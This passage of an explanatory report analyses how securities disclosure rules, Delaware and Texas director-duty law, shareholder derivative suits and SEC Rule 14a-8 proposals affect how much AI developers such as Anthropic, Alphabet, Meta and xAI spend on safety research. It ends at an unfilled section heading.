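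The number of pages a prospectus has about risks is a poor measure of danger, though. Long lists of risks are normal in a prospectus, as finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News, and a thorough list helps protect a company from lawsuits.

Alphabet has been public since Google's listing in 2004 and updates its risk factors every year. In its annual report for 2018, it warned that products using AI could raise ethical, technological and legal problems and damage its brands. That warning is much milder than Anthropic's, although Alphabet's Google DeepMind also builds some of the most powerful models.

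Materiality depends on the size and variety of a company's business as well as on the danger of its models. An accident that would ruin a specialised AI developer might cost Alphabet only part of its profits, since it also sells advertising and cloud computing. A safety budget of $1 billion would be about 2% of the $49.3 billion that Alphabet spent on research in 2024. A specialised developer could therefore include long warnings about a model that a larger, more varied company would cover in a few paragraphs.

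### Liability for false statements

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who buy shares in a public offering sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact or left out one that the company had to disclose. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors and the banks that underwrite the offering can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. Congress later gave companies some protection for forecasts, but not for those made in an initial public offering.

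A specific claim about safety spending could therefore be expensive if it were false. An offering of $64.4 billion at $78 a share is about 826 million shares. Suppose Anthropic stated that it had spent 10% of its research budget on safety, the true figure was 5%, and the shares fell to $5 below the offering price when the error became public. The buyers could claim about $4.1 billion, less any part of the fall that Anthropic could prove had another cause.

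General statements carry much less risk, because courts usually dismiss claims based on vague corporate optimism. In the prospectus, Anthropic says it believes that safe AI is a collective responsibility and "that the market will reward it". Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes a passage in which the company tells investors it can't assure them it will achieve its stated purpose. Anthropic also describes decisions to release a model as judgement calls and does not guarantee that its safeguards are adequate (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*).

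OpenAI's promise to give its safety team 20% of its compute would have been risky in a prospectus. Breaking such a promise is not necessarily fraud, because shareholders generally have to show that the company did not mean it or had no reasonable basis for it. But a lawyer would probably have advised OpenAI to soften the promise or leave it out. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that leaving information out violates a central part of the SEC's main anti-fraud rule only if the omission makes something else the company said misleading.

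So far, the best-known cases about exaggerated AI claims have concerned what a product could do. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the SEC a total of $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. In 2025 the SEC accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases when contract workers were making them by hand.

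A closer parallel is the shareholder suit against Massey Energy after an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 people in April 2010. Shareholders accused Massey of misleading them about its safety record, and the company that had since bought Massey agreed to pay $265 million to settle.

The threat of such suits discourages companies from lying, but it also makes them reluctant to commit to a future budget. Reporting last year's safety spending is less risky, provided the company can explain how it arrived at the figure. A disclosure rule with a standard definition would reduce the risk further, since a company could show that it had followed the definition.

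### State laws and the White House accord

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements but generally allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has added a requirement for independent audits.

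These laws directly address danger to the public, so a developer has to explain its precautions whether or not they matter to investors. They also apply to unlisted companies. But none of the three appears to require a figure for safety spending. A developer could describe the same tests whether five people or five hundred worked on them, and an auditor who confirmed that the tests took place would not need to publish their cost.

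The penalties are also small for a company of Anthropic's size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, which is about as much revenue as Anthropic took in every 12 minutes, on average, during the first nine months of 2026. The hypothetical $4.1 billion claim by shareholders is about four thousand times the maximum fine. This gap supports Dean and Larsen's suggestion to move compute disclosures into financial reports.

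On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but its reported terms do not include spending figures. The accord is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it. However, if a listed company falsely told investors that it was complying, they might be able to sue over that statement.

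### Whether disclosure raises spending

Some of the best evidence on safety disclosure comes from American mines. After the Upper Big Branch explosion, Congress required mine owners that file reports with the SEC to include their safety violations and deaths. The federal mine safety agency already published these records online, so the law mainly brought them to investors' attention.

Hans Christensen and three other accounting researchers studied the change in a 2017 paper, comparing mines whose owners had to make the new disclosures with mines whose owners did not. The disclosures reduced safety citations by 11% and injuries by 13%. They also reduced output per hour of work by about 0.9%, which suggests that owners gave up some production to make their mines safer.

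The study measured results, so it does not show how much more the mine owners spent on safety, but it does show that disclosure to investors can change a company's behaviour even when the information is already public. The same might happen if AI developers had to list serious incidents in their annual reports. But inspectors already visited the mines and recorded violations in a standard form, whereas AI developers mostly discover and classify their own incidents. A developer that feared bad publicity could look less hard for them.

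Evidence on spending figures is less encouraging. Since 2014, India has required large companies to spend 2% of their average profits on social causes. In the early years, a company that spent less generally only had to explain why in its annual report. Dhammika Dharmapala and Vikramaditya Khanna found that companies spending less than 2% before the rule increased their spending, while those spending more reduced it.

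A published figure for AI safety spending could have the same effect. If most developers reported spending about 5% of their research budgets on safety, investors might ask a company at 2% why it spent so little and a company at 10% why it spent so much. Developers could also raise their figures by relabelling capability research as safety research, while mine owners can't easily reclassify injuries.

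## McRitchie v. Zuckerberg and the duties of directors

Disclosure rules let a company's board decide how much to spend on safety. In 2022 a shareholder asked a Delaware court to hold that Meta's directors had to weigh the harm Meta does to the rest of the economy. Delaware law governs the directors of Meta, Alphabet and Anthropic because those companies incorporated there, so the case bears on how much an AI developer's board is allowed or required to spend on safety.

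### The claim against Meta

James McRitchie, the shareholder, was already well known for submitting proposals for companies' annual meetings. The Shareholder Commons, a nonprofit that wants investors to think about their whole portfolios, supported his lawsuit, according to *DE Chancery Confirms Fiduciary Duties are Firm-Specific* (2024).

McRitchie relied on internal Meta documents that a whistleblower had disclosed. He alleged that Meta knew Instagram worsened body-image problems for one in three teenage girls, and that it had changed Facebook's algorithm in a way that increased use of the site but spread more false and angry posts. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Vice Chancellor Laster (2024) had to assume at this early stage that these allegations were true, so the court never tested them.

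McRitchie argued that these practices hurt the economy, and with it the other companies that Meta's shareholders own. He did not argue that they hurt Meta, which made a profit of $39.3 billion in 2021. Institutions held 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares, and the law requires many of them to diversify. Mark Zuckerberg owned 13.6% of the company but controlled most of the votes through dual-class shares. Outside directors had to own at least $750,000 of Meta stock.

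McRitchie said these concentrated holdings gave the directors a conflict of interest. If the court had agreed, the directors would have had to prove that their decisions were entirely fair to diversified shareholders, a much harder test than the business judgment rule. As a fallback, he suggested trying the new duty only at companies large enough to affect the whole economy.

The complaint also compared the $5 billion of safety spending that Meta's board had cited in opposing shareholder proposals with the $44 billion the company spent buying back its own shares in 2021.

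### Why an index fund might want safety spending

An index fund owns a small part of nearly every large listed company. The alignment project in the earlier example costs a company 10, brings it 6 and brings outsiders 24. A fund that owns the same fraction h of every listed company gains:

h × (24p − 4)

Here p is the share of the outside benefit that reaches other listed companies. The fund gains if p is more than one-sixth. If p is a half and the fund owns 5% of each company, it gains 0.4. A founder who owns 13.6% of the developer and little else loses 0.54 on the same project.

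The difference is greatest for disasters. Owning shares in many companies protects an investor against the failure of one, but not against an event that damages most of them at once. A developer's founder can lose no more than his stake, while an index fund also loses money on its other shares.

The theory depends heavily on p, which nobody can measure well. Jeffrey Gordon, a law professor at Columbia, notes in *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) that the harms McRitchie described have no clear effect on other companies' shares. A teenager's distress mostly hurts her and her family. An AI system that disrupted banks or power supplies would make a better case, since many listed companies would lose money.

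A diversified investor's interests can also conflict with the public's. Laster cites law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who point out that an investor with shares in several competitors may gain if they all produce less and charge more. A fund that owns shares in Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta might therefore want them to slow their AI race for reasons unrelated to safety.

### The ruling

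Laster dismissed the case on April 30, 2024. He held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company, whatever else the shareholders own. He wrote that no Delaware court had needed to say this before because it was so basic.

He found the rule implied in many decisions of the Delaware Supreme Court. In *Revlon* (1986), for example, the court required directors who had decided to sell the company to get the best price for its shareholders, and it did not consider whether the sale would help the economy.

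Cases about conflicts of interest supported the same conclusion. Delaware judges usually trust a director more if he owns a lot of the company's stock, and they worry about one with a financial interest on the other side of a merger. Under McRitchie's theory, the director with a large holding would have the conflict, while one with shares in both companies might be closer to the ideal. Laster also traced the duty to early nineteenth-century American decisions, which based it on the money that shareholders had entrusted to a particular company.

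McRitchie argued that the law should change if it did not already support him. Laster replied that a trial judge could not overrule the Supreme Court. He added that the change would be unwise anyway, because judges would have to decide whether directors had proved that their business decisions did not harm the economy.

He took more seriously the argument that companies profit from harms they don't pay for, but thought regulation should deal with the problem. A company that disliked a strict Delaware rule could incorporate in another state. Companies that want to serve diversified investors can already write that aim into their charters. They can also become public benefit corporations, as Anthropic has. At Meta, either change would need the consent of Zuckerberg, whose control was part of McRitchie's complaint.

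McRitchie seems not to have appealed. The ruling comes from a trial court, but it rests on Supreme Court decisions that make a different result unlikely unless the legislature changes the law.

Two points in the opinion support safety spending. Laster says that directors can and should consider effects on society when these bear on the company's long-term value, since a company that becomes a pariah won't prosper for long. He also says that directors are disloyal if they knowingly break the law because doing so is profitable. This gives directors a reason to comply with legal safety requirements beyond avoiding the penalty. Directors who deliberately ignored California's reporting rules to save money, for example, would breach their duty to the company, however small the fine.

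Gordon agrees that courts can't force a board to serve diversified investors, but thinks Laster went too far in suggesting that a board may consider only its own company. Boards already adapt to diversified shareholders, for instance by not expanding into unrelated businesses, because investors can spread their risks more cheaply themselves. Gordon argues that directors may also choose to avoid harming the wider economy, and that shareholders who object can vote against them. The disagreement matters little in practice, because a board that wants to fund safety research can nearly always link it to the company's long-term interests.

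### How far directors may go

People who think directors must maximise profit often cite *Dodge v. Ford*, a 1919 Michigan decision that Laster also quotes. Henry Ford stopped paying special dividends although his company had a large surplus. He planned to cut car prices and build a huge new factory, and he testified that he wanted to share the benefits of industry with as many people as possible. The Dodge brothers, who owned 10% of the company, sued. The court said a business corporation exists primarily for its shareholders' profit, and it ordered a dividend of about $19 million. But it refused to stop the factory, because judges are not business experts.

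Delaware's nearest equivalent is *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). eBay owned 28% of Craigslist, a website whose founder, Craig Newmark, and chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, kept most advertisements free. They adopted a measure that would have prevented eBay from buying more shares, and said it protected the site's culture of public service. The court struck it down, holding that directors of a for-profit company can't justify such a measure with a purpose that is not meant to increase the company's value for shareholders. eBay had not challenged the free advertisements, and the court did not order Craigslist to charge for them.

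Both judgments went against people who openly gave a reason unconnected with shareholders' returns. When directors give a business reason, the business judgment rule usually protects them. A shareholder can overcome the rule by showing, for example, that the directors had a personal interest, did not inform themselves or acted in bad faith. Showing only that the decision lost money is not enough.

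Suppose a company with Meta's 2021 profit gives 1% of it, or $393 million, to open safety research. The board records that it expects the programme to attract good scientists, produce methods the company's engineers can use, and reduce the chance that a competitor's accident leads to harsh regulation of the whole industry. The directors read a report on the likely costs and benefits, and none of them has a stake in the laboratories that receive the money. A shareholder lawsuit over the gift would almost certainly fail, even if the research produced nothing useful.

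If the board gives no reason, its legal position is weaker but still fairly good. Section 122(9) of Delaware's corporation law lets a company make donations "for the public welfare or for charitable, scientific or educational purposes". Courts still ask whether the amount is reasonable. In *Theodora v. Henderson* (1969), the Court of Chancery approved a gift of $528,000, or 2.8% of the company's $19.1 million income. The court used the limit on federal tax deductions for gifts, then 5%, as a guide. A gift of 1% looks safe by comparison.

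Laster, however, reads *Theodora* as a case in which the directors rationally believed that the gift would benefit the company. On that reading, a board with the power to donate must still consider shareholders. A judge could often supply a reason that the directors had left out, such as goodwill, but would find it harder to defend a board that said the research would never benefit shareholders and that it didn't care. A much larger gift would also be harder to defend. If the company gave away half its profit, or almost $20 billion, it would have to explain why shareholders should not receive the money, as Ford had to.

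Silence may also cost the company money. If its taxable income equals its profit and it makes no other gifts, it can't deduct any of a donation of exactly 1%, because only gifts above that floor qualify for the charitable deduction. If the payment counts as a business expense instead, the company saves $82.5 million in tax. But tax law has a stricter test for business expenses than Delaware law does, so the reasons in the first version of the example might satisfy a Delaware judge but not the IRS.

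### When directors must act

Directors also have a duty of oversight, named after *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million because of illegal payments to doctors. Shareholders can sue directors who made no good-faith attempt to set up a system for reporting important risks to the board, or who consciously ignored warnings from such a system. These claims are hard to win, because poor judgment or even carelessness isn't enough.

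For many years courts dismissed most lawsuits accusing directors of failing to oversee their companies. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let one proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for discussing it, and warnings to managers never reached the directors. Blue Bell pointed out that inspectors visited its factories and that managers reported to the board on operations. The court said the board needed its own way to monitor food safety, because a company that makes only ice cream can't survive if customers think its product is unsafe to eat.

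The Court of Chancery applied this reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and that after the first crash the directors treated the problem mainly as a public relations issue. The court allowed the claim to proceed. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing, and the company agreed to add a director with safety experience. Neither the Blue Bell nor the Boeing case went to trial, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

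Dangerous model behaviour is probably as central to a specialised AI developer as contamination was to Blue Bell. The argument is weaker for Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising. Food and aircraft makers also had to obey detailed safety laws, and Delaware judges have been much less willing to hold directors liable for overlooking a business risk than for failing to monitor legal compliance. In 2009, for example, a Delaware court dismissed most of a case over Citigroup's losses on subprime mortgages. The new state laws on AI safety therefore make an oversight claim easier to bring, because shareholders can now allege that a board failed to monitor compliance with them.

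McRitchie made both kinds of oversight claim. He said that Meta had no system for monitoring the damage it did to diversified investors, and that the board had ignored warnings in the press. Both claims failed because the directors owed no duty to those investors as owners of other companies. Other Meta shareholders got further with a claim based on a legal violation. They sought $8 billion from Zuckerberg and other current and former executives over the company's privacy violations, and the parties settled at the start of the second day of trial in 2025, according to DLA Piper (2025).

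An AI developer's board could meet its oversight duty by creating a safety committee, requiring the results of dangerous-capability tests before each release, having serious incidents reported directly to directors, and recording how it responded. Some of this work is safety research, and an interpretability tool that reliably detected deception would also help the board oversee the company. But directors would learn nothing from a published alignment proof about the model they are about to release, so the duty gives them no reason to pay for one.

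Directors' duty of oversight does not set a minimum budget for safety research. Directors who read a worrying report, discuss it in good faith and lawfully release the model anyway have usually done what the law requires. They may also worry that more research will produce more warnings for a plaintiff to quote. But refusing to look for risks is also legally risky, since *Marchand* concerned a board that had no system at all for monitoring food safety. The easiest course is to pay for regular tests that answer known questions, which leaves out much exploratory research.

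### Alphabet's $500 million settlement

Alphabet provides the clearest example of a lawsuit committing a technology company to spending that earns no revenue. Two shareholders filed derivative suits in 2021 against its directors and officers over alleged antitrust violations, according to The D&O Diary's *Alphabet Settles Antitrust-Related Derivative Suit for $500 Million* (2025). In the settlement, the company agreed to spend $500 million over ten years on its compliance system (Reuters' *Google to spend $500 million revamping compliance in shareholder settlement* (2025)). It also promised to create a board committee on risk and compliance and to preserve more of its employees' communications. The changes must stay in place for at least four years, according to AppleInsider's *Google commits $500 million to settle shareholder lawsuit*.

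The shareholders' lawyers, Scott+Scott, called the money "enforceable funding" in their *Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2025). Judge Rita Lin asked how much of it was new. Alphabet confirmed in its *Defendants' Response to Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025) that it had promised to spend at least $500 million, not an additional $500 million. It could not say what it would have spent otherwise, because it had no central record of its compliance spending, and it called any estimate speculative.

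It is unknown how much the settlement will increase Alphabet's spending. The promised average of $50 million a year adds nothing if Alphabet would have spent $60 million a year anyway, but adds $30 million a year if it would have spent only $20 million. The $50 million is only about 0.1% of what Alphabet spent on research in 2024.

Some of the reforms were also under way before the settlement. Alphabet had begun centralising its compliance work in about 2022 and had already changed its policy on internal chat messages. It argued that the lawsuit still deserved credit because these changes came after the shareholders sued, and the settlement prevented the company from dropping them. Courts often accept this argument, partly because companies might otherwise delay useful reforms until they settled. But Alphabet also said it was responding to tighter regulation around the world, and conceded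 that it might have adopted some measures without the lawsuit.

Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025) reported that Judge Lin entered the final judgment in October 2025 and kept the power to enforce the settlement. In the same month, Alphabet removed civil and human rights from the written responsibilities of its board committees, according to a shareholder proposal in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. The settlement strengthened the board's oversight of legal compliance but did not commit it to oversee other harms.

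A similar settlement after an AI accident could set a minimum for testing, security and incident reporting. The most useful part of such a settlement might be a duty to track spending. Alphabet must now develop a way to track its compliance costs across the company, which is more than any AI developer has to do for safety research. But shareholders would probably have to wait for an accident or a violation before they could sue, and they would have little reason to ask for research that helps competitors.

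### Limits on shareholder suits in Delaware and Texas

Delaware made some of these lawsuits harder in March 2025 with a law known as SB 21. The law added protections for directors, set clearer standards for deals with controlling shareholders and limited demands for company records, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds the Validity of Senate Bill 21* (2026). Deals with controlling shareholders are now safe from most legal challenges if they are approved by an informed committee of disinterested directors, by disinterested shareholders, or by both, depending on the deal (Larkin, Micheletti and colleagues, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions*, 2026). The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the law in February 2026, ruling that the legislature could limit judges' powers in this way and apply the limits to earlier deals (Reed Smith, *Delaware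 Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*).

The limit on records matters most for safety. Shareholders in both the Blue Bell and Boeing cases obtained internal documents before they sued, and used them to show what the board had failed to discuss. SB 21 did not change directors' duty of oversight, but it generally restricts shareholders' requests for documents to formal records, such as minutes and papers prepared for the board. A shareholder can still discover that an AI developer's directors never discussed tests for dangerous capabilities, but may find it harder to get the emails in which employees warned about those capabilities.

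Texas has gone further with *S.B. No. 29* (2025), which presumes that directors of listed companies act in good faith, on an informed basis, in the company's interests and within the law. A plaintiff must rebut one of these presumptions and prove a breach involving fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law. A claim that directors never set up a safety system might fail unless the plaintiff could show that they left it out on purpose. Companies can also refuse a request for records if they reasonably conclude that it is connected with a current or expected derivative suit.

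A listed Texas company may also require shareholders to own up to 3% of its equity before they bring a derivative suit (Dykema, *Corporate Law Overhaul*, 2025). A court upheld this rule in a case where the company had adopted its threshold only after a shareholder sent a formal demand (Dunshee, *Derivative Suits*, 2026).

SpaceX, xAI's owner, has adopted the full 3%. At the company's earlier valuation of $1.25 trillion, a shareholder would have needed about $37 billion of stock to sue, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions*. Deminor's *How SpaceX’s IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders* puts the value implied by the listing price at $1.77 trillion, which raises the figure to about $53 billion. Alphabet was worth roughly $2 trillion when it settled, so a 3% rule would have required about $60 billion of stock, far more than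 the pension funds that led that case could have held.

Fortune (2026) concluded that only Elon Musk was likely to own enough SpaceX stock to sue. The Texas law lets shareholders who act together count as one, so several large funds might reach the threshold jointly. But big index fund managers seldom bring such suits, even though the diversified-owner theory suggests their investors would benefit most from preventing a disaster.

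These limits protect boards that spend generously on safety as well as boards that spend nothing. A small SpaceX shareholder could not bring a derivative suit to stop the company from giving 1% of its profit to open safety research, or to challenge xAI's safety testing as inadequate. Musk holds 85.1% of the votes, according to National Law Review, so he can choose the directors who set the budget.

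## Shareholder votes on AI at Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple

Shareholders who don't own enough stock to sue a company's directors can still ask for a vote at its annual meeting. Under SEC Rule 14a-8, which dates from the 1940s, anyone who has held at least $2,000 of a listed company's shares for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one year can submit a proposal. Unless an exception applies, the company must print the proposal in its proxy statement, the document it sends to shareholders before the meeting.

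### One proposal at Apple

In 2023 the AFL-CIO Equity Index Funds, which invest for union pension plans, submitted a proposal to Apple. They asked for a public report on how the company uses AI and for any ethical guidelines it had adopted, according to PRI's *Report on the use of AI at APPLE INC*.

Apple tried to keep the proposal off the ballot, telling SEC staff that it concerned ordinary business operations and was an attempt to micromanage the company, Governance Intelligence reported. At the time, companies that wanted to leave out a proposal usually asked the staff for a "no-action letter", an assurance that the staff would not recommend enforcement if they did. On January 3, 2024, the staff declined to give Apple one (SEC, 2024). They also turned down Paramount, which had received a nearly identical proposal, because the subject "transcends ordinary business matters" (SEC, 2024).

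Eight days later, Apple (2024) published its proxy statement, in which the board opposed all five shareholder proposals. The board said a report on AI would be too broad and could reveal the company's plans to competitors. Bowyer Research (2024), a conservative consultancy, also urged shareholders to vote against the AI report proposal.

Many investors also pay proxy advisers to recommend how to vote, but these recommendations don't decide the result. Before Microsoft's December 2024 meeting, Glass Lewis (2024), one of the two largest advisers, supported a proposal on AI misinformation and opposed one on data centres in countries with poor human rights records. The proposal it supported got 19% of the vote, and the one it opposed got 32%.

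On February 28, 2024, 37.53% of Apple's shareholder votes supported the proposal for an AI report. Even a majority would not have bound the board. Stuart Riddick of the asset manager abrdn told ESG Investor (2024) that he was disappointed by the defeat but encouraged by the level of support.

A company can refuse to include a defeated proposal in its proxy statement again if support was too low. The proposal needs 5% support if shareholders have voted on it once in the previous five years, 15% if they have voted twice and 25% if they have voted three or more times. The AFL-CIO funds' proposal easily cleared the 5% threshold.

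### What shareholders have asked for

The table lists some of the main AI proposals at the four companies. Microsoft's counts come from its *Form 8-K* for the 2023 meeting, its *Form 8-K* (2024) and the results Microsoft (2025) posted online. PRI's *Report on Ethical AI Data Acquisition and Usage at Apple Inc* gives Apple's 2025 result. For 2026, *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) and *Meta AGM Results* reproduce figures from the companies' filings. The 2024 figures for Meta and Alphabet are approximate.

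| Company and year | Request | Sponsor | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 2023 | Report on AI misinformation | Arjuna Capital | 21.2% |
| Apple 2024 | Report on use of AI and ethical guidelines | AFL-CIO Equity Index Funds | 37.5% |
| Meta 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | Arjuna Capital | About 17% |
| Alphabet 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | Arjuna Capital | About 17% |
| Microsoft 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | Arjuna Capital | 18.7% |
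| Microsoft 2024 | Report on sources of AI data | National Legal and Policy Center | 36.2% |
| Apple 2025 | Report on sources and use of AI data | National Legal and Policy Center | 11.6% |
| Microsoft 2025 | Report on oversight of AI data | National Legal and Policy Center | 13.4% |
| Meta 2026 | Report on oversight of AI data | National Legal and Policy Center | 10.2% |
| Alphabet 2026 | Report on oversight of AI data | National Legal and Policy Center | 12.2% |
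| Alphabet 2026 | Report on AI misinformation | Vancity Investment Management | 9.3% |
| Alphabet 2026 | Make the audit committee responsible for overseeing AI | SHARE, for a Canadian church pension plan | 3.7% |
| Alphabet 2026 | Report on water use and AI | Inspire Investing | 1.5% |

None of these sponsors asked a company to spend money on safety research. Arjuna Capital (2023) came closest, asking Microsoft to report on the harm its AI might do by spreading misinformation, its plans to address that harm and how well those efforts worked. Microsoft could have answered by describing its existing work. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, wanted companies to assess the risks of improperly using other people's data to build AI, according to PRI's *Report on AI Data Usage Oversight at Microsoft Corporation*. That assessment would deal mainly with privacy and copyright,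 so an alignment team would have little to contribute.

Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) calculates that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% of the vote in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. The decline partly reflects a larger and more mixed set of proposals, including a request for a workers' council on AI at Amazon that got 0.001%. But at Microsoft, support for a report on AI data fell from 36.2% to 13.4% in one year, although the two requests were similar.

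Shareholders were particularly unwilling to tell a board how to organise its oversight. Glass Lewis suggests that investors will override directors only if a proposal's sponsor identifies a clear problem and a sensible solution. It also suggests that some investors may have worried about overloading Alphabet's audit committee. Alphabet's board replied that it already had technical expertise and a new risk and compliance committee.

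Microsoft's next annual meeting is on December 8, 2026, according to Microsoft's *Annual Meeting* (2026). AktienCheck's *Microsoft Aktie* (2026) lists four shareholder proposals for it, on climate disclosure, human rights checks, data operations in conflict regions and separating the jobs of chair and chief executive. The proposal on AI data isn't among them. It got less than 15% of the vote the second time, so Microsoft was entitled to leave it out.

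### Votes without the founders

Alphabet and Meta have dual-class shares, which give their founders a larger share of the votes than of the equity. Alphabet's Class B shares carry ten votes each and make up 6.9% of its shares but 58.9% of the voting power. Its ordinary Class A shares carry one vote each, and its Class C shares, which employees receive as pay, carry none.

If founders and other insiders vote against a proposal, its official result is:

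official support = outside support × (1 − insiders' share of votes cast)

The insiders' share of votes cast is larger than their share of voting power because many small shareholders don't vote. Mark Zuckerberg held 60.8% of Meta's voting power at its 2026 meeting, but he cast about 69% of the votes on the shareholder proposals. Even if every other voter had supported a proposal, it would have received about 31%.

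*Meta AGM Results* subtracts Zuckerberg's votes from the votes against each proposal to estimate how the other shareholders voted. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* does the same with Alphabet's Class B votes.

| Proposal in 2026 | Official support | Estimated outside support |
|---|---|---|
| Meta: one vote per share | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Meta: oversight of AI data | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Alphabet: one vote per share | 31.1% | 95.9% |
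| Alphabet: oversight of AI data | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet: AI misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet: audit committee oversight of AI | 3.7% | 11.5% |

At Alphabet and Meta, most outside shareholders' votes supported equal voting rights, but the founders defeated those proposals with the extra votes their dual-class shares give them. The AI proposals would have failed even without the founders' votes, so dual-class shares don't explain why they failed.

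A technology proposal at Palantir, a data analysis company, may have come closer. The Catholic congregation that asked the company for a human rights assessment said 56% of investors other than insiders voted for the proposal. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) quotes this figure.

The estimates for Alphabet assume that every Class B share voted with the board. If some did not vote, the calculation removes too many opposing votes and overstates outside support. Share structure may also not be the only reason support differed between the companies, since the request about AI data got only 13.4% at Microsoft, which has one class of shares.

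Founders' votes also affect whether sponsors can resubmit a proposal. Without Zuckerberg's support, a proposal at Meta needs about 48% of the other votes to reach 15% of the total, and 81% to reach 25%. The proposal on AI data won about a third of outside votes at Meta in 2026, but the company can exclude it in 2027 because its share of the total was near 10% in two votes. Alphabet can also exclude it in 2027.

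### Requests about budgets

A binding shareholder proposal to spend more on safety research would usually be improper, because state law gives the board the power to manage the company. Sponsors therefore word their proposals as requests.

Even a request can fall under the ordinary business exception. The exception covers decisions so basic to running a company that shareholders can't practically supervise them, and proposals that probe too deeply into complex matters. Dividing a research budget fits both descriptions. A proposal can still qualify for a vote if it raises a policy issue that goes beyond daily business, as SEC staff decided AI did at Apple, but it must also leave managers enough room to decide the details.

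Consider three ways of asking an AI developer about safety:

- Spend at least 10% of research compute on safety. The company could probably exclude this, because it replaces managers' judgement with a fixed number.
- Publish the share of research compute and salaries that goes to safety. This asks only for information, so it has a better chance, but the company could argue that its subject is still the research budget.
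- Report on the risks of serious harm from the company's models and its efforts to reduce them. This resembles proposals that have reached ballots, and the company could comply without giving any figure for spending.

In February 2025, SEC staff made it easier for companies to exclude shareholder proposals by asking whether an issue was significant to the particular company, whereas earlier guidance had considered its importance to society. The change probably matters less for a specialised AI developer, which would struggle to argue that the safety of its models is unimportant to its business.

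### The SEC's withdrawal

In November 2025 the SEC staff stopped answering almost all company requests to exclude shareholder proposals. Deloitte's *SEC Releases Updated Statement on Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8* (2026) explains that they kept one exception, for proposals that were improper under state law. On August 14, 2026, they stopped answering those requests as well. They also ended a simpler procedure for obtaining a letter of no objection, according to Keel, May and Pustulka's *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* (2026). Rule 14a-8 still applied, but each company now had to decide for itself whether it could exclude a proposal.

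Amazon's record shows how much the staff's review had mattered. In 2025 Amazon sought to exclude twelve proposals. The staff agreed that it could exclude five, sponsors withdrew three, and four reached the ballot. *AI Proxy Wars* (Rinkerman, 2025) describes one of the four, which asked how Amazon would meet its climate commitments despite AI's energy needs. It won 20.1% of the vote. In 2026 Amazon gave notice that it would exclude seven proposals, and none of them reached a vote. By contrast, Alphabet filed one such notice in each year, and Meta went from two to none.

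A sponsor whose proposal is excluded can sue the company. Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* (2026) counted five such lawsuits in one month, compared with fewer than 30 in the previous 50 years. One plaintiff, a New York City pension fund, settled with AT&T over a proposal on workforce diversity. A shareholder with $2,000 of stock is unlikely to pay for a federal lawsuit to get a proposal on the ballot.

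On September 16, 2026, the SEC proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8, which governs shareholder proposals. The proposal, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), would leave their regulation to state law and companies' own charters and bylaws. The commission now believes it never had the authority to adopt the rule in its present form and, according to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Rule 14a-8* (2026), that the rule's age does not make up for this.

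SEC Chairman Paul Atkins also objects to how people use the rule. One person accounted for about 41% of the proposals voted on in the 2025–26 season, and only 8% of his proposals won a majority, according to *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance). Investors who petitioned the SEC to keep the rule said proposals are one of the few ways scattered shareholders can hold managers to account, ESG Dive reported. They suggested that the SEC could end the staff's review and still keep the rule.

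Without the rule, a shareholder could still raise a proposal at the meeting if state law allowed it. But according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026), the shareholder would generally have to prepare and distribute separate voting materials unless state law or the company's own rules required the company to print the proposal. The company could also vote on the proposal using the proxies it had collected, except those from shareholders who ticked a box to prevent this.

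The effect would vary by state, because Alphabet and Meta are Delaware companies, Microsoft is incorporated in Washington and Apple in California. Texas already lets its listed companies require a proposal's sponsor to hold $1 million of stock or 3% of the votes, and to seek support from holders of two-thirds of the voting power. Holloway (2026) reports in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* that Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' right to make proposals through 2027.

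### The retreat of large asset managers

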